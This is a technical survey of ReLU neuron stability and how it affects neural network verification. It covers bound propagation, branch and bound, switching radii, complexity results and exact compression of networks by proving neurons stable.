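# Neuron stability in ReLU networks and its relation to the outcomes of neural network verification

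## What a verifier proves and what it means for a ReLU neuron to be stable

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a statement about a network holds for every input in some set. Running a collision-avoidance network on a million simulated encounters only shows what it does in those encounters, while a verifier must also cover the infinitely many encounters in between.

Much of the research concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so each neuron is either on or off for a given input. This switching makes the networks hard to reason about. A neuron is stable if it stays on, or stays off, across the whole set of inputs a verifier must cover, and the verifier can then handle it with ordinary linear arithmetic. Running every training image through the network shows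 which neurons never switch on that data, but those neurons may still switch for other inputs in the verifier's set. Papers often use "stable" for both kinds of neuron.

### Pre-activations and activation patterns

Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, write a ReLU network layer by layer. With two hidden layers it looks like this:

- z₁ = W₀x + b₀, then h₁ = max(z₁, 0)
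- z₂ = W₁h₁ + b₁, then h₂ = max(z₂, 0)
- f(x) = W₂h₂ + b₂

The W's are matrices of learned weights, the b's are learned offsets, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The entries of z₁ and z₂ are the pre-activations, the numbers the neurons compute before the ReLU is applied. A neuron is active on an input if its pre-activation is positive for that input, and inactive otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of neurons that are active on it.

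When the activation pattern is fixed, each ReLU either copies its pre-activation or outputs zero, so a diagonal matrix D, with ones for the active neurons and zeros for the inactive ones, can replace the maximum in each layer. The network then reduces to f(x) = Kx + c, where K = W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀ and c combines the offsets. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron, and the network is a single affine map within it. The difficulty is that a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

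### The verification problem and its outcomes

A verification problem consists of a network f, an input region X and a property P of the output. The verifier has to decide whether f(x) satisfies P for every x in X. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, two hidden layers of two neurons each (A and B, then C and D) and two outputs. The input region is −2 ≤ x₀ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, and the property is that the first output exceeds the second.

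The property is verified if the tool proves it, and falsified if the tool finds a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output violates P. If the tool runs out of time or its calculations are too coarse to do either, the problem stays undecided.

Verification tools print UNSAT when a property is verified and SAT when it is falsified, the reverse of what a newcomer would guess. This is because the standard file format describes a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates P, and the description is satisfiable if such an x exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives a sense of how often each outcome occurs. Of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, correctly returned UNSAT on 1,982 and SAT on 1,182, which leaves 209 without a correct answer.

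Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample, as the organisers did. An UNSAT answer depends on the tool's reasoning about inputs that nobody ran. One entrant, SobolBox, uses sampling in place of that reasoning. It evaluates the network at many points of the region, searches for extreme outputs, and reports UNSAT if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because the search may miss an input whose output falls outside the range. For the same reason, sampling cannot prove that a single neuron is stable.

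### Three things called stability

Neuron A in the toy network has the pre-activation 0.4x₀ − 0.5x₁ − 0.8. Over the box, this ranges from −2.1 to 0.5, so A is off for some inputs and on for others, which makes it unstable. Over the smaller region where both coordinates lie within 0.5 of zero, the pre-activation is at most −0.35, so A is stable and inactive. Stability therefore depends on the input region as well as the neuron. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) explains that, unless all its incoming weights are zero, a ReLU is on for some conceivable incoming values and off for others, so only limits on the valid inputs can make it stable.

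Suppose we test A on ten inputs drawn uniformly at random from the box instead of computing its range. A is on only in a triangle at one corner that covers 7.8 per cent of the area, so all ten inputs miss the triangle about 44 per cent of the time. When they do, A is sample-stable, meaning that it never switches between on and off across a stated finite set of inputs, but it is still unstable over the box. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on removing superfluous neurons, calls a neuron "inactive" if it outputs zero on the entire training set, which is sample stability under another name. In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues warn that a neuron can be stable on the training data without being stable over the inputs that a verification problem describes. They train networks to have more stable neurons, guided by six estimators. Two use sampled points, and the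 other four propagate whole sets of inputs through the network to narrow the gap between these two kinds of stability.

Then there is the matter of what a verifier can establish. In the toy network, a first calculation places the pre-activation of neuron D between −0.16 and 0.9, and a costlier one places it between 0.0 and 0.9. D was stable over the box all along, but only the second pair of bounds makes it provably stable. (Papers differ on whether a pre-activation of exactly zero counts as on or off. The ReLU outputs zero either way.)

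Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, distinguish the two notions with separate equations, one for the true sign of the pre-activation throughout the region and one for the signs of the computed bounds. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that the exact question is NP-hard, so verifiers use the computed bounds. The number of stable neurons a tool misses depends considerably on the method and the layer. For networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues found that the simplest way of computing bounds overcounted the unstable neurons in the third layer by 128.5 per cent. A more careful version overcounted them by less than 36.8 per cent there, and by less than 0.4 per cent in the first two layers. The neurons a paper counts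 as "unstable" are therefore often those that the chosen method failed to prove stable.

If all the sampled inputs lie inside the region, a provably stable neuron is stable and a stable neuron is sample-stable, but neither converse holds. Serra and colleagues point out that stability is easier to refute than to prove, because one input that switches the neuron on and one that leaves it off are enough to refute it, whereas a proof must account for every input in the region. Training data can therefore show that a neuron is unstable over any region that contains them, but not that it is stable over a region that also contains other inputs. If the data lie outside the region, they cannot show instability there either. For example, a neuron that is active for some training inputs and inactive for others may never switch among slightly altered copies of one test image.

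Two other uses of "stability" are not relevant here. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* applies the term to outputs that change little when the inputs change, and Pérez-Corral and colleagues apply it to activation patterns that settle during training.

### The regions that verifiers cover

The training set is the easiest region to handle. It is finite, so we can answer any question about the network's behavior on it by running the network on each member, without a proof technique. When people observe that a neuron never switches, they usually observe it on the training set.

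Research on image classifiers most often uses the L-infinity ball as the region, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of a given input by at most a radius ε. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, so with ε = 0.1 each of an image's 784 pixels can independently become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. The property is usually that the predicted class stays the same throughout the region, and the largest ε for which it does is the image's robustness radius. Xiao and colleagues verified MNIST networks at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and networks that classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255.

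Some problems let only a few pixels vary and hold the rest fixed. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for VGGNET-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whose 18 problems range from altering a single pixel to altering all 150,528 input values. A region with one free pixel is a line segment, however large the network. A neuron has far fewer ways to switch along that segment than in the full ball of the same radius, which contains it.

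The full pixel box, [0,1]^784 for MNIST, is the other extreme. It contains every grey-scale image of that size, almost all of which look like television static. Serra and colleagues need this region because they delete or merge stable neurons and want the smaller network to agree with the original on every valid input, even implausible ones. A ball of radius 0.1 spans at most a fifth of the box's width in each of the 784 dimensions, so it fills less than one part in 10^547 of the box's volume.

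For networks with a handful of physical inputs, the natural region is the operating range. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and five outputs, the smallest of which determines the advisory. The five inputs, with the ranges MathWorks lists, are the distance to the other aircraft (0 to 60,760 feet), the direction to it and its relative heading (each from −π to π), the aircraft's own speed (100 to 1,200 feet per second) and the other aircraft's speed (0 to 1,200 feet per second). The competition's 186 problems for these networks use ten properties, which cover only parts of the operating range.

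A MathWorks example covers the whole input range of one network. It cuts each input's range into 12 slices, which gives 248,832 boxes, and checks whether the advisory stays the same throughout each box. The tool verified 88,334 boxes, falsified none and left 160,498 undecided. Every verified box had the advisory "clear of conflict". Presumably some of the undecided boxes straddle a boundary where the advisory changes, so the property is false there, and in others the bounds were too loose to prove it. The counts don't show how many boxes are of each kind. Finer slices would leave a smaller share of the range undecided, but with five inputs, doubling the slices per input to 24 would produce 2^5 = 32 times as many boxes.

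### One verification run, step by step

Most leading verifiers begin with bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, lower and upper limits guaranteed to contain each pre-activation. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, uses whichever end of each input range gives the lowest or highest result. For neuron A, the lower limit is 0.4 × (−2) − 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −2.1 and the upper limit is 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × (−1) − 0.8 = 0.5. For B, Duong and colleagues' verifier finds limits of −0.6 and 1.2. The ReLU turns these into output ranges of 0 to 0.5 for A and 0 to 1.2 for B, which become the input ranges for C and D.

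Interval arithmetic's weakness appears in the second layer, where it treats A and B as if they could reach their extreme values together, although both depend on the same x₀ and x₁ and may never do so. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) note in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the resulting bounds typically grow exponentially with depth. Stronger methods therefore bound each pre-activation between two linear functions of the network's input, which lets them account for the neurons' shared dependence on that input.

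Linear functions pass through the weight matrices without loss, but no linear function matches the bend in a ReLU that can switch, so the verifier replaces that ReLU with a linear relaxation. If the pre-activation z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the relaxation allows any output between two lines. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be set anywhere between 0 and 1. For neuron A the upper line has a slope of about 0.19. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.40, and this slack feeds into every later layer.

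The verifier does not need to relax a stable neuron. If l is at least zero, the output equals z across the whole region, and if u is at most zero, the output is 0. Both functions are linear, so the verifier represents them exactly.

In the toy problem, the verifier next subtracts the upper limit of the second output from the lower limit of the first. A positive result would prove the property. The result is −0.1663, which is inconclusive because a counterexample may exist or the limits may just be too loose. A verifier may find a candidate counterexample in the relaxed problem that the real network handles correctly. Such a candidate is spurious, and the search continues. Here the verifier computes tighter limits, which narrow C to between −0.3 and 0.09 and show that D is always active. The result improves to −0.0942, which is still below zero.

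The verifier then uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into the case where the neuron is active and the case where it is inactive, and bounds each case separately. The chosen neuron is linear within each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. Duong and colleagues' verifier splits on B. With B inactive, the margin rises to 0.0001, which is positive, so that case is closed. With B active, the margin is −0.0941, so the verifier splits that case again, on A. It never splits on D, because one of the two cases would contain only inputs that put D exactly at zero. Not having to split on D alone cuts the worst case from 16 combinations to 8. The property holds for this network, so the answer to the whole problem is UNSAT.

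The procedure ends at the latest once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, because each remaining case is then exactly linear. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) notes that if the bound in one of these cases is still negative, the verifier can construct a real counterexample from it. On hard problems, the verifier usually runs out of time before it has split every unstable neuron. Unstable neurons also add work for verifiers that use a general optimisation solver, since these need a yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron but none for a stable one.

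Each split also shrinks the set of inputs, so a neuron that is unstable over X can become stable within a branch. Duong and colleagues built their verifier around finding such neurons during the search. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modify two verifiers, one of which chooses each split by trying several and counting how many other neurons each one makes stable. If a split makes a neurons stable in one branch and b in the other, its score is ab/(a + b + 1). The formula favors balanced splits because a lopsided split leaves one branch nearly as hard as before. A split that makes five neurons stable in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that makes nine stable in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8.

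The computation needed for verification therefore depends less on the size of the network than on the number of neurons the verifier may have to split. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. In the worst case, the first needs 2^100 branches and the second 2^200. Both are too many to check, so verifiers depend on bounds tight enough to close most branches long before the last split.

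## What theory says about moving from data points to input regions

A neuron that is active on every training image has been checked at only finitely many inputs. Proving that it stays active throughout a ball or box requires an argument that links those images to all the inputs around them. The argument is simple algebra for first-layer neurons, but for deeper neurons no known algorithm can quickly determine in every case whether the neuron stays active.

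### Smaller regions have more stable neurons

A neuron that is stable on an input region X is also stable on any sample S or smaller region inside X, because stability is a condition on every input in a set. Shrinking X can therefore make an unstable neuron stable but never make a stable one unstable.

A neuron can be stable on the sample S but unstable on the region X, even when it has only two inputs. Take z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. At the sample points (0.4, 0.5), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.3), z equals 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, so the neuron is active on the whole sample. Over the unit square it is unstable, because z is positive at these points but equals −0.5 at (0, 0). The neuron is inactive only in a triangle at that corner, which covers an eighth of the square.

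Over the L-infinity ball of radius ε around (0.4, 0.5), the lowest value of z is 0.4 − 2ε, reached where both coordinates have dropped by ε. The neuron is therefore stable up to ε = 0.2, but the ball of radius 0.21 contains (0.19, 0.29), where the neuron is off. A list of test points alone could not have proved this. The proof works because z is linear apart from a constant, so its minimum over a box lies at a corner that we can identify in advance.

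Linearity also implies that if z is positive at three points, it is positive at every weighted average of them, so the neuron is stable over the triangle they span. Likewise, a first-layer neuron that is active on a whole training set is active on every weighted average of the training inputs. These averages don't include every input in an L-infinity ball. Some pixels at the edge of the frame are black in every MNIST training image, and hence in every average, but the ball contains images in which those pixels are brighter. In the second layer, a neuron can be active at two inputs and inactive at their average. For example, the pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 is 0.5 at x = −1 and at x = 1, but −0.5 at x = 0.

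A neuron can also be stable over each of two regions but unstable over their union. In the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.1, 0.1), z runs from −0.5 to −0.1, so the neuron is stable and inactive. In the ball of the same radius around (0.4, 0.5), it is stable and active, so it is unstable over the two balls together.

A verifier that splits the problem has to keep track of the same distinction. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* removes stable neurons before verification starts, and it uses only bounds from the linear relaxations alone, because bounds that also use a split constraint hold only for a subset of X. For example, in a branch that requires a neuron to be inactive, that neuron is trivially stable, even if it is not stable over all of X.

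### The switching radius

The two-input calculation works for any first-layer neuron. Let its pre-activation at some input be z, with weights w₁ to w_d. Moving each coordinate by at most ε changes the pre-activation by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), and the neuron reaches that limit when every coordinate moves in the direction its weight dictates. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use this formula to turn linear functions into numerical bounds at every layer. The neuron keeps its sign exactly as long as ε is at most

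r = |z| / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

This is the neuron's switching radius at that input. It ignores the limits of the pixel range. A pixel at 0 or 1 can change in only one direction, so when the input has such pixels, the true radius may be larger than r, but it is never smaller.

Suppose a neuron takes an MNIST image as input and has 784 weights, each 0.05 in size, with z = 2. The absolute weights add up to 39.2, so r ≈ 2/39.2 ≈ 0.051. Shifting every pixel by about 0.051, which the eye would barely notice, can therefore cancel the pre-activation, whereas at least 40 pixels would have to flip between black and white to do the same. At ε = 0.1, the smallest radius that Xiao and colleagues used for MNIST, the pre-activation ranges from −1.92 to 5.92. The neuron is unstable there, even if it never changed state across the training images.

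For deeper neurons, *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) measures the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region, the polyhedron of inputs that share its activation pattern. Within that region, every pre-activation z is an affine function of the input, so each neuron has a single set of combined weights. Dividing |z| by the sum of the absolute values of those weights gives a distance for each neuron, and the smallest of these distances is the radius up to which no neuron switches.

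The other distances are less reliable because once one neuron switches, the combined weights of every later layer may change. A neuron with a computed distance of 0.08 might therefore switch at 0.06 or not until 0.2.

### Stable neurons that the bounds miss

Bounds can fail to show that a neuron is stable, as in the first calculation for neuron D in the toy network. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1. This is always 0.1, so the neuron is stable and active. But interval arithmetic gives each ReLU the range 0 to 1 and combines the maximum of one with the minimum of the other, which produces bounds on either side of zero, −0.9 and 1.1.

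A method that tracks the dependence on x fixes this case. Both first-layer ReLUs are active over [0, 1], so the method replaces each with x, and x − x cancels. If we widen the region to [−1, 1], both ReLUs become unstable and the method has to relax them separately. At x = 0, the relaxation allows each one any output from 0 to 0.5. The first can therefore be 0 while the second is 0.5, so the best lower bound the relaxation gives on the pre-activation is −0.4, even though the true value is 0.1 across the whole region.

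Choosing better lines does not help here. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes a limit on every method that relaxes neurons one at a time, even with the tightest convex shape around each ReLU. Relaxing several neurons jointly can avoid this limit, and so can branching. If we branch into the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are linear in each case and the bound is exactly 0.1.

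The gap between the number of neurons that are stable and the number that can be proved stable tends to widen as the input region grows. A larger region makes more early neurons unstable, and each of these loosens the bounds on neurons in later layers.

### What held-out inputs can establish

Data can bound how often a neuron changes state, although they cannot prove that it is stable over a whole region. Suppose a neuron was on for the whole training set, and let p be the probability that a fresh input from the same source turns it off. The chance that n independent fresh inputs all leave it on is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. So if none of the n inputs turns the neuron off, p is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For the 10,000 test images of MNIST, this bound is about 0.03 per cent.

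This holds for one neuron chosen beforehand. To make the claim for 1,000 neurons at once with the same overall confidence, we have to allow for the chance that some passed by luck, so the limit for each rises to about 10/n.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) builds a verification method on similar reasoning. It runs random points from the input region through the network and takes the lowest and highest pre-activation of each neuron as estimated bounds. The paper gives a formula for the number of points needed to cover a chosen share of the region with a chosen confidence. One neuron needs 299 points for 95 per cent confidence and 99 per cent coverage, in line with the 3/n rule. If 1,000 neurons must together cover 99 per cent, each needs about 988,000 points. Even then, inputs in a small share of the region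 may produce pre-activations outside the estimated bounds, so a neuron that looks stable under them is not provably stable.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the training inputs, because training fitted the weights to them. As an extreme case, suppose the inputs have 784 coordinates and come from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero, and the neuron has no bias. Whatever its weights, a fresh input then turns it off half the time. But if there are 784 linearly independent training inputs, we can choose weights that give z = 1 on all of them. The neuron then never switches across the training set, and applying the rule would put p below 0.4 per cent when it is actually 50 per cent. Real training sets usually contain many more inputs than a neuron has weights, so the true error is probably much smaller, but we can't calculate it from the rule.

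The guarantee also fails if the input distribution changes. The neuron x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is always on when both inputs are drawn from the range 0.3 to 1, however many fresh inputs are tested. If both are instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, it is off an eighth of the time.

The last obstacle matters most for verification, and it remains even when the sample comes from exactly the right region. Suppose points are drawn uniformly from the ball of radius 0.1 for the earlier neuron with 784 weights and z = 2. The random pixel changes mostly cancel, so the pre-activation has a standard deviation of only 0.08, and zero is about 25 standard deviations away. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the chance that a random point turns the neuron off below one in 10^44. But at one corner of the ball the pre-activation is −1.92, so a verifier has to treat the neuron as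 unstable, even though it would almost certainly look stable in any feasible number of samples.

### The cost of an unstable neuron

The relaxation of an unstable neuron is loosest at z = 0. With bounds l and u on the pre-activation, the height of the upper line at that point is

−lu / (u − l),

which is the relaxation error there. It is always less than the smaller of |l| and u, so a neuron that barely crosses zero costs little. For the 784-weight neuron the error is zero up to the switching radius of 0.051, then 0.33 at ε = 0.06, 1.45 at ε = 0.1 and 3.67 at ε = 0.2. A count of unstable neurons registers only the crossing at 0.051, although most of the damage to the bounds comes later.

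The effect on the output also depends on how later layers use the neuron's output. For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2021) bounds the total error by a sum over neurons, with each term scaled by the weight connecting that neuron to the output. If that weight is zero, the neuron adds nothing to the bound, however wide its range.

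*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the error as the area between the relaxation and the true ReLU. The part of that area above the ReLU is −lu/2. Splitting the neuron reduces the area to zero but adds a second case, so with U unstable neurons the search can require examining up to 2^U combinations of active and inactive states.

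Many of those combinations may not occur for any input, especially when only a few input dimensions vary. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane in the input space, so the number of combinations that occur is the number of pieces into which the hyperplanes cut that space. With two inputs and 100 unstable neurons, the hyperplanes are 100 lines that cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so at most 5,051 of the 2^100 combinations describe a region with nonzero area.

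*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends this count to deep networks by cutting each piece again at every layer. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of pieces grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the argument gives a limit of roughly 10^38 pieces, compared with 10^90 on–off combinations. Both are too many to enumerate, but the limit on pieces grows exponentially with the number of free inputs. This is why a region with one or two free inputs can be manageable when a ball in which every pixel can vary is not, even for the same network.

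### How hard the exact question is

One pass over the weights is enough to decide whether a first-layer neuron is stable in a ball or a box. For an arbitrary neuron in a network, the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* proves this by attaching one more ReLU to a network's output, which makes that output the new neuron's pre-activation. The new neuron is stable if the output never changes sign, so a fast test for stability would also decide whether the output ever changes sign, which is a hard problem.

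The difficulty already begins in the second layer. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) translates a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network with one hidden layer. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a set, where a clause has a form such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Each clause becomes four ReLUs. For "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", three of them compute ReLU(xⱼ − ½), one for each variable, with output weight ⅔. The fourth computes ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 − ⅓) with output weight −1. When every variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false), the weighted sum is ⅓ if at least one variable is 1, because the fourth neuron subtracts the surplus when two or three are. If all three are 0, the sum is 0.

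Soltanalian proves that intermediate values such as 0.7 never give a larger output than the nearest true-or-false assignment. With m clauses, the largest output over the unit box is therefore (m − k)/3, where k is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied. A second-layer ReLU takes this output minus (m/3 − 1/6) as its pre-activation. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the pre-activation reaches 1/6 there, and it is negative when every input is ½, so the neuron is unstable. If no assignment does, the pre-activation never exceeds −1/6, so the neuron is stable. Deciding whether this neuron is stable therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

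Serra and colleagues' remark that stability is easier to refute than to prove has a counterpart in complexity theory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) explains that the usual certificate for a failed property is an activation pattern and the constraint it violates, which a linear program can check quickly. Proving that a property holds is co-NP-complete, and some true properties have no short certificate unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers believe is false. The same applies to stability. One input that activates a neuron and one that doesn't are enough to refute its stability and are easy to check, but finding them may take exponential time.

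Soltanalian shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights and biases does not always make verification easy. The noise is Gaussian and independent for each parameter, with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, against original values between −1 and 1. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, no verifier that always answers correctly has a polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network. Under that assumption, the difficulty does not depend only on weights that line up exactly. The simplex method for linear programs, by contrast, has very slow worst cases that small random noise disrupts, which explains why it is fast in practice.

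The proof starts from 3-SAT problems in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. The largest output of the network is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The noise shifts the output by an amount that grows with m, but more slowly than the margin, so the threshold still gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).

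This theorem concerns worst-case networks and does not predict running times for trained ones. Soltanalian lists conditions under which fast algorithms remain possible, including a fixed number of inputs and a bounded number of unstable neurons. The construction meets neither condition, and all 4m ReLUs that encode the clauses are unstable over the unit box. The theorem therefore does not weaken the case for training networks to have few unstable neurons.

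Wurm shows that verification is probably even harder if the weights themselves may vary within small intervals, as they might after a hardware fault. This holds even for networks in which every node passes its input on unchanged. Such networks have no neurons that can switch, so making neurons stable would not remove this difficulty.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not specify how slow an algorithm must be. To be more precise, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT with n variables requires time exponential in n. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both refutations come with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

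The refutation doesn't affect the NP-hardness of stability and of verification, or Soltanalian's theorem, because none of these results depends on the hypothesis. It does remove the support for a conclusion that Froese and colleagues drew in a version of their paper dated September 2026, a few weeks before the refutation. They had shown that if the hypothesis holds, listing all the linear regions, which takes time of about n^((ℓ−1)d), is essentially the best possible method. That result no longer rules out a much faster method.

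Nobody has found one, though. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that refuting the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Froese and colleagues also have results that rest on a weaker assumption, which the refutation leaves open. If that assumption holds, no algorithm has a running time that is a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs.

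The new algorithm will not make verifiers faster either. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables, and the same obstacle presumably applies to networks with numerical weights. More fundamentally, Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best proven running time is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

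### Stable neurons and false properties

If every neuron is stable over the region, the network is a single affine function there, and the verifier can immediately determine whether the property holds. The property may still be false. One example is the network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 1.5 with x between 0 and 1, and the property that f(x) is positive. The pre-activation lies between 1 and 2, so the only neuron is stable and f(x) = x − 0.5, which is negative at x = 0.

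Conversely, a network with many unstable neurons can be easy to verify. Let f be 1 + ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀), with each input between −1 and 1. All 100 neurons are unstable, so the worst-case number of subproblems is 2^100. But ReLU outputs are never negative, so f is at least 1 everywhere, and interval arithmetic proves that f is positive without splitting any neurons.

For image classifiers, *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* compares the distance from an image to the nearest point where a neuron switches with the distance to the nearest point where the class would change if the current affine function continued to apply. If the switching point is nearer, its distance is a lower bound on the robustness radius, which may be much larger. If the class boundary is nearer, its distance is exactly the robustness radius, and a slightly larger ball contains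 a misclassified image even though no neuron switches within it.

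## Formal tests of neurons that never switched on sampled inputs

Several researchers have taken neurons that never switched between active and inactive on sampled inputs and tried to prove that they never switch anywhere in an input region. Most wanted to shrink networks, not verify them. A proof matters for shrinking because deleting a neuron that is off for every training input may change the output for some other input.

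Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam (2019), in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks*, found the minimum and maximum of each neuron's pre-activation over a chosen domain by solving mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, used the same idea in a compression algorithm called LEO and tested it on MNIST networks with two hidden layers. Solving separate problems for every neuron is slow, and the 2021 paper by Serra and colleagues replaced them with a single search.

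### One search for all the neurons

The 2021 algorithm, ISA (Identifying Stable Activations), starts by running the training set through the network, which takes a few seconds on a graphics processor. Any neuron that is on for one image and off for another is unstable, so ISA drops it. The remaining neurons form two lists, those that no training image turned on and those that no training image turned off.

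ISA then searches the full pixel box for an input that puts as many listed neurons as possible into the state they have not yet shown. It describes each ReLU to the solver exactly, using a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. With z for the pre-activation, h for the output and s for the amount by which z falls below zero, the constraints are:

- z = h − s
- 0 ≤ h ≤ M·a
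- 0 ≤ s ≤ μ·(1 − a)

Interval arithmetic gives M and μ, which limit how far z can rise above zero and fall below it, respectively. When a is 1, s must be 0, so h equals z. When a is 0, h must be 0. The solver maximises the sum of a over the neurons never seen on, plus the sum of 1 − a over the neurons never seen off.

If the solver finds an input with a total above zero, at least one listed neuron has switched, and ISA removes it from the list. If the solver proves that the maximum total is zero, no input in the box can switch any of the remaining neurons, so they are all stable.

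If the sample missed the corner where neuron A of the toy network is on, A is on the first list. Neuron D, which is always active, is on the second. The solver might return x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −1, where A's pre-activation is 0.5, so A comes off the list. No point in the box gives D a negative pre-activation, so the next search ends at zero and D is stable.

Every round except the last removes at least one neuron from the lists, so a network with N neurons needs at most N + 1 rounds. In practice, ISA does this in one run of the solver and updates the lists whenever the solver finds a solution. It also uses the solver's intermediate results, in which a may be a fraction. These results don't describe real behaviour of the network, but each contains an input, which ISA runs through the real network to see whether it switches any neurons.

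A run that finishes determines whether each neuron is stable. Serra and colleagues stopped runs after three hours and excluded unfinished runs from their summaries. Most of the excluded runs were on deeper networks, and for some settings with five hidden layers, only one or two of the five runs finished.

### How many neurons stayed fixed

Serra and colleagues trained fully connected classifiers with two to five hidden layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The widest classifier had two layers of 800 neurons each. They varied the strength of ℓ1 regularisation, a training penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights towards zero.

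On average, 31.93 per cent of the neurons in the MNIST classifiers never switched state on the training data, compared with 40.86 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 41.98 per cent for CIFAR-100. Few of these sample-stable neurons switched state on the test images: 1.16 per cent for MNIST, 0.60 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 1.19 per cent for CIFAR-100. An MNIST network with 200 neurons would therefore have about 64 sample-stable neurons, of which fewer than one on average would switch state on the test set. In LeNet, a small convolutional network, 1.06 per cent of the sample-stable neurons switched state on the CIFAR-10 test images. Deleting those that switched had no net effect on accuracy at most of the regularisation strengths tried.

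The full pixel box is a much harder test. For networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the table gives the percentage of neurons that the compression algorithm could remove without changing the output anywhere in the box, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Strength of ℓ1 penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (97.9) | 0 (54.3) | 0 (25.2) |
| 0.000025 | 0 (97.9) | 0 (53.8) | 0 (24.8) |
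| 0.00005 | 0.1 (98.1) | 31 (53.6) | 36 (24.0) |
| 0.0001 | 3.4 (98.1) | 36 (52.3) | 42 (23.4) |
| 0.0002 | 18 (97.9) | 45 (50.1) | 51 (21) |
| 0.0004 | 23 (97.3) | 56 (46.3) | 53 (19) |

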